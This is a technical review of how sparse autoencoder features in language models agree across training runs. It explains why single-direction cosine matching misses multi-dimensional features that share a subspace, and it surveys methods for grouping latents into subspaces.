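# Measuring whether interpretability features agree across training runs using subspace geometry

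## Background: dictionaries of features, features with several dimensions, and what counts as a separate run

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by breaking its internal computation into parts that a person can understand, called features. A feature might correspond to a percent sign after a number, an adverb of frequency such as "often", or a day of the week. The procedure that finds features starts from random numbers, and running it again from different numbers often produces a different list. It is hard to tell whether two lists really disagree, because some features occupy a plane or a larger space instead of a single line, and the same plane can be described by infinitely many choices of axes. Subspace geometry, the part of linear algebra that compares whole lines, planes and higher-dimensional spaces, measures agreement regardless of the choice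 of axes.

### Activations and dictionaries

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, called the activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test case, $d$ is 768.

Reading those numbers one at a time does not get far. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, meaning its own weighted combination of neurons. This can work if only a few features are present in any one input. They therefore write an activation $x$ as

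$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset, each $d_i$ is a vector of length one, and $f_i(x)$ is the amount of feature $i$ in this input, which is zero for most $i$. The set of directions is the dictionary, and the coefficients for one activation are its code. Finding both from data is an old problem called dictionary learning. When there are more directions than numbers in the activation, the same activation generally has infinitely many exact decompositions. Sparsity, the demand that few coefficients differ from zero, is what narrows the choice, so any claim that a decomposition is the right one leans heavily on it.

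### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that compresses nothing but has to rebuild each activation from a few active entries. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the baseline form as an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

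The encoder subtracts an offset, multiplies by a matrix with $n$ rows and sets every negative result to zero (ReLU). The result is the code $z$, and each of its $n$ entries is a latent. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it is active. The number of latents usually far exceeds $d$; Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million on activations from GPT-4.

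Two SAEs can have different parameters and still compute the same function. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that reordering the latents leaves the function unchanged, provided the encoder rows and decoder columns are reordered in the same way. Doubling a decoder direction and halving its latent's activation would also leave the function unchanged, but standard training prevents this by fixing every decoder direction at length one.

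Sparsity enters in one of two common ways. The older method adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the code's entries times a constant $\lambda$, to the squared reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The penalty pushes unneeded latents to zero, but it also shrinks the needed ones. For example, if the correct value of a single active latent is 3 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(3 - z)^2 + z$, which is smallest at $z = 2.5$. Gao and colleagues saw the same bias in trained models. When they kept the set of active latents fixed and re-optimised only their values, the values rose on average.

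The TopK method drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The surviving values do not shrink, and the experimenter sets the sparsity directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it. However, every token gets exactly $k$ latents, no matter how simple or complicated the token is, whereas under an L1 penalty the number varies from token to token. Gao and colleagues themselves consider the fixed number probably suboptimal.

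Both methods treat latents individually, and nothing in either loss groups them. This does no harm as long as every feature is one-dimensional.

### Features with several dimensions

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found features that span more than one dimension. They took roughly 25,000 decoder directions from an existing SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, grouped them into 1,000 clusters by angle, and reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time. In one cluster, the tokens for the seven days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order. Other clusters held the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century.

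The circle appears in the second and third principal components of the cluster, the directions along which its points vary second and third most. The first component tracks intensity, or how strongly the feature is present, which shows up as the radius of the circle. Engels and colleagues remark that the whole structure is perhaps better described as a cone, so even in this standard example, the feature may have three dimensions rather than two.

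Their general definition is short. A feature with $d_f$ dimensions is a function that assigns a point in $d_f$-dimensional space to each input in some subset of all inputs, and the feature is active on that subset. On its own this is too generous, since any two unrelated one-dimensional features could pass as one feature with two dimensions. They therefore ask whether the feature is irreducible. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift of its axes, it falls apart in either of these ways:

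- The coordinates split into statistically independent groups. Latitude and longitude are their example: the two often occur together, but they give separate pieces of information.
- The feature is a mixture of pieces that never occur together, at least one of them with fewer dimensions. A set of dog breeds, each with its own axis and only one switched on at a time, would be such a mixture.

An ideal circle survives both tests. Under any rotation of the axes, a point's horizontal coordinate determines its vertical coordinate up to a sign, so the two are never independent. A straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so no line can contain a large share of the data.

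Real activations satisfy this only to a degree. For the weekday cluster, Engels and colleagues rotated the axes through a full turn and found that one coordinate always carried at least 0.95 bits of information about the other. On the same test, a synthetic irreducible feature scored 2.68 bits and a synthetic reducible one 0.37. They also found that the thin straight band holding the most points contained 47.5% of the weekday cluster, compared with 18% of the irreducible synthetic feature and 64% of the reducible one. The weekday cluster falls between the two synthetic features on both measures, though it ranked ninth among the 1,000 clusters when they combined the scores.

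Interventions in larger models give better evidence that the circle is a real unit. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 got only 8 of the 49 weekday problems right, so this evidence that models use the circle does not extend to the GPT-2 circle.

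Continuity is another reason to treat the days of the week as one feature rather than seven. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggests that if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be evidence for a single multi-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B and found that it placed phrases for very early or very late on a given day towards the neighbouring day. Olah adds that every direction inside such a feature has a fixed meaning, but none is privileged. Counting each direction as a separate feature would therefore give infinitely many features.

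It is unclear how common these features are. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 clusters from Mistral 7B and found that only those for days and months were clearly irreducible and interpretable. They could not tell whether other such features were absent or their method was too weak to find them. More recent work suggests these features may be more common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows smooth curved structures for age, temperature, colour and weekday in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries whose units are blocks, which are groups of decoder directions that switch on and off together. They found that concepts in a vision model typically had two to four dimensions.

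In a toy experiment, Engels and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle in two dimensions. With two latents, the SAE had to use both on every point and shift its offset to cover the whole circle, at a sparsity loss of 1.93. With ten latents, the decoder directions spread out around the circle and only some were active on each point. Two seeds gave nearly equal sparsity losses of 1.27 and 1.28, and a circle has no natural starting point, so nothing in the data determines where the ten directions should go. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of covering tiling. Each latent detects one stretch of the shape, and only the latents' joint activity shows the position along it.

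### Describing a plane without choosing axes

A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some given vectors. One non-zero vector gives a line through the origin, and two vectors that point along different lines give a plane. To describe a $k$-dimensional subspace of the activation space, one can pick an orthonormal basis, $k$ vectors of length one at right angles to each other, and place them as the columns of a $d \times k$ matrix $U$. Then $U^\top U$ is the identity matrix. The product in the other order,

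$$P = U U^\top ,$$

is the projector. It sends any activation to the nearest point of the subspace.

Take $d = 3$ and the horizontal plane. The plainest basis uses the first two coordinate axes:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = UU^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the activation $x = (3, 1, 5)$ the projector returns $(3, 1, 0)$. Now turn the axes within the plane by about 53 degrees:

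$$U' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The coordinates of the same point change from $(3, 1)$ to $(2.6, -1.8)$, and neither new axis coincides with an old one. The projector does not change. For example, its top left entry is $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$, and the entry beside it is $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$.

This holds for every subspace. Any two orthonormal bases of the same subspace differ by a $k \times k$ rotation or reflection $Q$, so that $U' = UQ$, and since $QQ^\top$ is the identity,

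$$U'U'^\top = U Q Q^\top U^\top = U U^\top .$$

Conversely, two subspaces with the same projector are the same subspace. Fel and colleagues use the same cancellation to argue that the unit of a block dictionary is the subspace, not any particular basis for it, because rotating a block's directions and rotating its code to match leaves the block's contribution to the activation unchanged. Decoder directions from an ordinary SAE are rarely at right angles, but the directions that tile one feature still span a subspace, which also has a projector.

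### Two kinds of rerun

"Running it again" can mean two things, and the difference decides what a comparison can show.

When only the dictionary seed changes, the network stays fixed and the dictionary is retrained. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, with the same data in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also varied the dictionary seed, using 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Because the network is fixed, every token has the same activation in every run, and each coordinate means the same thing in every dictionary. One can therefore compare directions or projectors directly.

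Two SAEs that share a random seed are a poor test of whether features agree across runs, even if the SAEs differ in other ways. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues had used those SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose concluded that the positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

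A new network seed means retraining the network and then training a dictionary on the result, so the activation space changes too. In a two-dimensional example from *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication (2022)*, training the same autoencoder several times on images of handwritten digits produced spaces with different coordinates but about the same distances between images. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds (2026)* assumes that random initialisation, data shuffling and similar sources of randomness rotate, reflect and rescale the space but preserve its angles.

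McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained an SAE on one Pythia-70m network and applied it to the activations of others that differed only in network seed. In most layers, the SAE reconstructed these activations worse than a constant guess at their average would have. After McCann fitted one rotation between each pair of activation spaces, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. These networks are small, and larger ones may not align as well. Still, the failure without rotation shows that two projectors from different networks are not directly comparable, even when $d$ is the same. One has to align the spaces first, or compare what the features do on shared data.

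A new network seed also adds possible explanations for any disagreement. The networks may have learned different things, or the same things in different coordinates. The difference may also come from the dictionary training alone, as it can on a single network.

### Why agreement matters

Bricken and colleagues asked whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and left the question open. The answer matters because, as Paulo and Belrose note, some researchers hope to list all the features of a model and then check safety properties against the list, such as that the model will never lie. That plan seems to assume a single correct decomposition, which repeated runs can test. If two runs on the same network return incompatible parts, the two lists cannot both be the network's unique parts, and there is no obvious reason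 to prefer either, since the same procedure produced both. Both lists may still be useful. Disagreement between runs on different networks is weaker evidence against a unique decomposition, because each network could have its own, but it does count against the idea that different networks share features.

Agreement between two runs is weaker evidence for a feature than disagreement is against it, because the runs share a method and usually the data, and an artefact of either could appear in both.

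However, the argument from disagreement works only if the parts are incompatible, and different directions can be compatible. Suppose a model places the seven days at equal distances around a circle centred on the origin. One run has decoder directions pointing at Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and another has directions pointing at Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. The closest pairs between the runs are one day apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.62. This is below the cut-off of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose use for a match, as do Gerasimov and colleagues. No direction in one run therefore matches a direction in the other, even though both sets span the same plane and have the same projector.

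Bhalla and colleagues suggest that much of the instability in SAEs could be of this kind, with different runs covering the same shape in different but equally valid ways. This explanation needs to be tested by measurement. Low agreement between single directions is well documented, but it could mean either that the runs learned different features or that they learned the same feature along different axes.

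## Comparing single directions across runs, and what that misses

Most of the evidence that runs disagree comes from comparing decoder directions one at a time. This procedure computes one number from two dictionaries of $n$ latents each, trained on the same activations with different dictionary seeds.

### From two dictionaries to one number

1. Scale every decoder direction to length one. Call the results $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for run A and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ for run B.
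2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair, $C_{ij} = a_i^\top b_j$. With 32,768 latents, this is a table of about a billion numbers.
3. Give each latent in run A a partner in run B. Best-partner matching takes the largest entry in each row of the table. One-to-one matching looks for the reordering $\pi$ that makes $\sum_i C_{i\pi(i)}$ as large as possible, which a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds exactly.
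4. Report the mean cosine of the matched pairs, or the share of pairs above a threshold. The usual threshold is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees.

The two matching rules give different scores when a run contains near-duplicates. Suppose two latents in run A have cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 with the same latent in run B, and 0.3 at best with any other. Best-partner matching gives both of them that partner, for a mean of 0.925. One-to-one matching must pair one of them with a different latent, and the mean drops to 0.625. In practice the choice has mattered little. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of latents above their threshold under either rule, and when Gerasimov and colleagues switched rules, the intersection of the two sets of matched latents was 97.8% of their union. The rules differ more in how much computation they need. The running time of the Hungarian algorithm,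 which is used for one-to-one matching, grows with the cube of $n$. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, gives figures of 8 hours and more than 300 GB of memory for 131,000 latents.

The choice between reporting the mean cosine and the share of pairs above a threshold matters more. A mean of 0.7 could describe a dictionary in which every pair has a cosine of 0.7, or one in which 70% of the pairs are identical and the rest are at right angles. The share of pairs above 0.7 differs between these two cases, but it counts a pair at 0.69 the same as a pair at 0. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, sensibly reports the mean (about 0.35), the median and the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

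EleutherAI chose a threshold of 0.7 because it excluded over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder directions led to different partners. This cut-off is based on data from one layer of Pythia 160M, and there is no obvious reason why it should suit every model.

Some studies also take the absolute value of each cosine, so that opposite directions count as identical. This can overstate agreement for an SAE whose codes cannot be negative. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the only exact symmetries of such an SAE are reordering and positive rescaling. Flipping a direction is not a symmetry, because the latent would have to become negative to compensate.

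A comparison by Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, shows how far these choices can move the answer. They compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations with one trained on 500 million. For 66.6% of latents, the encoder and decoder directions led to the same partner, which sounds like substantial agreement. The mean decoder cosine was 0.454, which sounds like much less. Only 2.2% of latents also had both cosines above 0.7. All three figures describe the same two dictionaries. (They do not measure the effect of the seed, since the two SAEs saw different amounts of data.)

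### What a strict rule finds

Paulo and Belrose use a strict version of the procedure. They match the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, one-to-one, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. They call all other latents orphans.

Their two 32,768-latent SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Both were TopK models trained on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M with 8 billion tokens. The cosines fell into a high group and a low group, so a threshold between them is at least not arbitrary. EleutherAI's blog post reports 53% for what appears to be the same set-up and rule. Neither text explains the gap, so a ten-point difference between two studies should carry little weight.

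Agreement was lowest in the largest model, Llama 3 8B, where two SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer shared only 30%. Model size and dictionary size both changed here, so this comparison alone cannot separate their effects. But within Pythia 160M, agreement also fell as the dictionary grew and as $k$, the number of active latents per token, increased, and it rose with longer training.

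Adding more seeds only slowly reduces the share of latents that have no counterpart in any other run. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that goes to zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unmatched however many runs were added.

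Orphans can also be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The algorithm matched it, at an alignment of 0.10, with a latent that responded to single characters inside longer words. On average, though, latents that recurred in more seeds had better descriptions.

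The activation function also affected agreement across seeds. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies had reported that more than 90% of latents recur on GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and ReLU.

### Why other measurements look better

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, and they argue that researchers should report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the mean absolute cosine after one-to-one matching:

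$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert a_i^\top b_{\pi(i)} \rvert .$$

Despite the name, it correlates nothing over data and uses only the decoder directions. They trained seven kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens each, with these results:

| How the SAE enforces sparsity | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Gemma-2-2B, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK: $k$ latents per token | 0.82 | 0.79 |
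| BatchTopK: $k$ per token on average | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated: separate on/off switch and strength | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka: BatchTopK with nested dictionaries | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal: penalty that sharpens during training | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU: learned threshold for each latent | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard: ReLU with an L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

A mean of 0.82 and a share of 42% are less contradictory than they look, because weak matches add to the mean but not to the share. But Song and colleagues' dictionaries also seem to agree more. For a TopK SAE on Pythia, 13,640 of their about 16,400 matched pairs have a cosine above 0.58. Given the mean of 0.82, more than half of all pairs must also be above 0.7.

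Several choices probably contribute. Their Pythia dictionary is half as wide, and their matching ignores encoder directions. They also tried a range of sparsity settings for each kind of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so the table shows the agreement possible with careful tuning rather than that of a typical SAE. For TopK on Pythia, the best setting was $k = 20$, the smallest value they tried. Their shorter training works in the other direction, since agreement rose throughout training both in their runs and in those of Paulo and Belrose, who trained on 16 times as many tokens.

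Stability can depend heavily on $k$. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m and called a latent stable if its best partner reached 0.7 in both of two other seeds. About 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and only 3% at $k = 256$. Most latents hardly ever fired at $k = 256$, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

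Tests on synthetic data, where the true directions are known, suggest why width and sparsity matter. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 true directions and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The best-matching latents recovered the true directions with a mean cosine of 0.95, but two runs agreed with each other only at 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, several latents can match the same feature well, and the extra latents differ between runs. In another synthetic test, SAEs recovered the true directions best when $k$ equalled the true number of active features, and recovery dropped faster when $k$ was too low than when it was too high.

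The two groups disagree about whether TopK or ReLU SAEs are more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found L1-trained ReLU SAEs more consistent on GPT-2, while the standard L1-trained SAE came last or joint last on both models Song and colleagues used. One likely reason is that Song and colleagues' standard SAEs contained many latents that rarely or never fired. Nothing makes these latents match across runs, so they lower the mean. Firing frequency also matters within a single dictionary. In the Pythia TopK SAEs, the mean cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the 33 most frequent. The ranking of activation functions therefore seems to depend heavily on tuning and on how researchers handle rare latents.

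Choi, Lim and colleagues (October 2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspect that the encoder is part of the problem, because it has to produce a code in a single pass and its errors then affect every update of the dictionary. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), changes the training procedure by removing the encoder. For each activation, it solves for the best non-negative code under an L1 penalty, then refits the chosen coefficients without the penalty to undo the shrinkage. After that, it updates the decoder directions, with an extra penalty on near-parallel directions that are active together.

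Across two vision models and two language models, ConSDL reached a mean decoder cosine of 0.84 between seeds. This is 17.6% above the average of six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% above the best of them. The gain is clearer in the number of reproducible latents. In the widest dictionaries trained on the vision model CLIP, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 latents had a cosine above 0.7 across seeds, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. But ConSDL took roughly eleven times as long per token to train as a ReLU SAE of the same width.

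Choi and colleagues also show that a worse dictionary can have a higher mean cosine. Removing the penalty on near-parallel directions raised the CLIP score from 0.78 to 0.85, but it also raised the number of near-duplicate latents from one to 5,564 out of 12,288. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without a count of duplicates.

ConSDL still assumes that every concept has a single direction, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts may not. Better optimisation may not help at all with those concepts.

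### One plane, two sets of directions

Take a feature that fills a plane, with its points spread evenly around a circle. Run A covers the plane with three decoder directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Run B has the same three directions turned by 60 degrees, so they point at 60, 180 and 300. With run A in the rows and run B in the columns, the cosines are

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & -1 \\ -1 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

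The largest entry in every row is 0.5. Both matching rules give a mean of 0.5, and no latent reaches 0.7, so the shared fraction is zero. Yet both sets span the same plane, as in the weekday example.

Both runs do equally well. For the point at 30 degrees on a circle of radius 1, run A adds 1.15 times its 0-degree direction to 0.58 times its 120-degree direction. Run B adds 1.15 times its 60-degree direction to 0.58 times its 300-degree direction. Both sums are exact and have the same L1 penalty. The average penalty around the circle is also the same for both dictionaries, so the loss doesn't favor either one, and the seed determines which one a run learns.

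Absolute cosines happen to rescue this example. Each direction in run B is the exact opposite of one in run A, so PW-MCC would be a perfect 1. That is the right verdict on the plane, but for the wrong reason, since a latent at 0 degrees and a latent at 180 degrees respond to opposite points. With more dimensions, absolute values no longer help. In a four-dimensional space, let run A use the four coordinate axes and run B use

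$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

These directions are also at right angles to each other and span the same space, but the absolute cosine between any direction from one run and any direction from the other is 0.5. The same construction in 16 dimensions gives 0.25.

More latents on the same plane produce the opposite error. If $m$ directions lie evenly around a circle, the nearest direction in the other run is never more than $180/m$ degrees away. With four directions, that is 45 degrees, a cosine of 0.71, which just passes. If two runs each have four or more evenly spaced latents, all of them will therefore count as shared, however far one set is rotated. In spaces with more dimensions, it takes more latents to guarantee a match.

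Cosines between single directions cannot show how much of the measured disagreement has this cause. But Gerasimov and colleagues find that directions which rarely recur lie in subspaces that do recur.

Lim and colleagues, however, found that latents with many close neighbours in their own dictionary were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region should leave freedom to rotate. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so these were not accidental matches with some nearby direction. Neighbouring latents that tile one feature would normally fire together on some tokens, so most crowded regions in these dictionaries are probably not tilings. The result does not show what happens to a plane with only two or three latents on it.

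### When a direction score is the right one

A one-dimensional feature spans a line, which has only one direction apart from its sign. If two runs find the same line, the cosine between their directions must be near 1 or −1, so a low absolute cosine means that they found different features.

Song and colleagues give conditions under which the data would determine every direction in a dictionary. The central one, the spark condition, requires that no two different codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries produce the same activation. If two dictionaries both satisfy it and both reconstruct a suitable set of activations exactly, they can differ only in the order and scale of their latents. This guarantee is far from practical because the theorem uses a set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ codes, which is about $10^{133}$ for $n = 16{,}384$ latents and $k = 20$. Song and colleagues therefore treat high scores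 on real models as empirical evidence of consistency, not as an application of the theorem.

A tiled plane violates the theorem's condition. The three directions of run A sum to zero, so adding the first two gives the same vector as negating the third, and two different codes produce the same activation. Any three latents in a plane are linearly dependent, so the theorem does not cover them for $k \geq 2$. The theory therefore supports comparing directions only when no group of latents tiles a feature.

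A direction score also suits claims about one particular latent. Researchers often remove a latent's contribution from the activations, an operation called ablation, to see what the latent does. To repeat the experiment with another SAE, they need a matching latent, and knowing that the other SAE has the same plane doesn't give them one. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of ablating a latent and, separately, its one-to-one match from another seed in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects on the model's output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the original latent's effect. The pass rates in three settings were 12%, 41% and 70%.

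A decoder cosine of 0.7 is a lenient standard for swapping one latent for another. Every pair that passed this test had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but in the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this condition still failed. Li predicted the results much better by requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, a rule that was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs.

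Li also tried to replace a latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. Among the thousands of weakly matched pairs, this worked at most 11 times in any setting. The second run may still have these features, because the 60-degree example would fail in the same way. Its latents switch on over different stretches of the circle, and even the best weighted sum of run B's contributions leaves about 64% of the squared size of one run A contribution unexplained, above the 25% that Li allows.

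## Obtaining a subspace for each feature

Comparing subspaces requires a subspace for each feature in each run, but an ordinary SAE returns only a list of latents, with no record of which ones belong together. Researchers can group the latents of a trained SAE afterwards, which takes little compute and works on existing SAEs. Alternatively, they can train a dictionary made of blocks, which requires a new training run and usually reduces reconstruction quality somewhat. Grouping is harder to trust because it depends on how the SAE happened to divide the feature.

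### Why an SAE spreads one feature over many latents

Part of the reason is geometric. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a feature that fills part of a $d_f$-dimensional subspace, contributes a vector of length $t$, and gets at most $k$ latents on any one token. If $k \geq d_f$, then $d_f$ directions reconstruct it exactly. If $k < d_f$, the number $N$ of directions needed to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ satisfies

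$$N \;\geq\; C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d_f-k)/k},$$

where $C$ depends on $d_f$, $k$ and how much of the subspace the feature fills, but not on $\varepsilon$.

The proof compares areas, as in this small case. Suppose the feature fills a whole sphere in three dimensions and the allowed error is 10% of the radius. If only one latent is active at a time, each latent can reconstruct the points within 5.7 degrees of its line. These points form two opposite caps that together make up about 1/200 of the sphere, so the SAE needs at least 200 latents. (If codes cannot be negative, each latent covers only one cap and this minimum doubles.) If two latents can be active, each pair covers a band that makes up a tenth of the sphere, so the SAE needs at least ten pairs, which requires at least five latents. With three active latents and codes of either sign, three latents are enough.

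The bound does not constrain a feature that gets as many latents as it has dimensions, and a real SAE with dozens of active latents often has enough for this. Dalili and Mahdavi tested the transition on synthetic activations, each the sum of four features out of 256. For 16-dimensional features, a TopK SAE with 64 active latents used about 32 latents per feature, while one with 32 active latents used 647. Four-dimensional features took about eight latents in both cases. The explained variance of the 16-dimensional features also fell from 93% to 47% with the smaller number of active latents, so the 647 latents partly reflect a failed fit.

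An L1 penalty favours extra directions even when the existing ones already span the subspace. Suppose two latents are at right angles and a point of length 1 lies halfway between them. Reconstructing the point takes two coefficients of 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41$\lambda$. A third latent pointing at it would need a single coefficient of 1, for a penalty of $\lambda$, so adding that latent lowers the loss without adding to the span. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction in the subspace lowers the loss, provided the feature fills a sphere evenly, the codes are optimal and $\lambda$ is not too large. Their proof does not cover TopK.

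Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent such a feature. In capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the subspace and fires on every point. In shattering, different latents fire on separate regions and rarely fire together. In dilution, which lies between the two, the active sets overlap but no small set accounts for the whole feature. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and reconstructed each known concept from increasing numbers of latents. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the concept's dimension, which indicates dilution. For the concept of years, some latents tracked the last digit and fired on every tenth year, while others tracked the decade.

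### Grouping latents after training

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by clustering latents according to their decoder directions. They computed the cosine between every pair of directions, linked the pairs above a threshold $T$, and treated each connected set of latents as a cluster. They also used spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a similarity graph into groups. To get a subspace from a cluster, they reconstructed activations using only its latents, discarded the tokens on which none of them fired, and took the principal components of the remaining reconstructions. They then ran the irreducibility tests on pairs of components.

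The method relies on latents tiling the plane densely. Twelve latents spaced evenly around a circle each have a cosine of 0.87 with their neighbours, so the links form a chain around the whole circle. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart have pairwise cosines of −0.5, so no positive threshold links them. The method therefore misses planes that an SAE captures efficiently, with a few directions far apart.

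Dalili and Mahdavi measured how redundant such clusters are in two published SAEs. They divided the number of latents in each cluster by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance among its directions. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral 7B. A large set of orthogonal directions would have a ratio of about 1.25, because 80% of them explain 80% of the variance. The clusters are therefore redundant, but less so than comparing their ratios with 1 would indicate.

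An alternative is to group latents by when they fire. Latents that jointly span a feature tend to fire together, while latents that divide it into regions tend to exclude each other. But separate concepts can also occur together. Dates often contain a month and a year, so latents for months and years will fire near each other even if the model represents the two independently.

Bhalla and colleagues try to separate these cases with an Ising model, borrowed from physics. They record each latent as $s_i = 1$ if it is active and $s_i = -1$ if not, then fit the log-probability of each on/off pattern $s$ as

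$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two latents depend on each other after controlling for all the others. A strong coupling of either sign counts as evidence that the two latents belong to the same feature. In a test on latents for colours, days and temperature, the couplings clearly separated the three concepts, and so did the simple probability that one latent fires given that another does. Decoder cosines and ordinary correlations failed to separate them. The test used only nine latents, three per concept, so it is weak evidence for any ranking of the methods.

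In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) show how much correlated concepts can hurt methods that group SAE latents by their firing statistics. They built synthetic activations in 128 dimensions from 64 straight features and 64 curved ones, with four present in each sample, and scored how much of each feature's variance a method recovered. One grouping method scored 0.60 on independent features and 0.41 when some features tended to occur together. Another fell less, from 0.65 to 0.59. It uses partial correlations, which, like the Ising couplings, discount indirect links. A dictionary trained with blocks scored 0.77 on both datasets.

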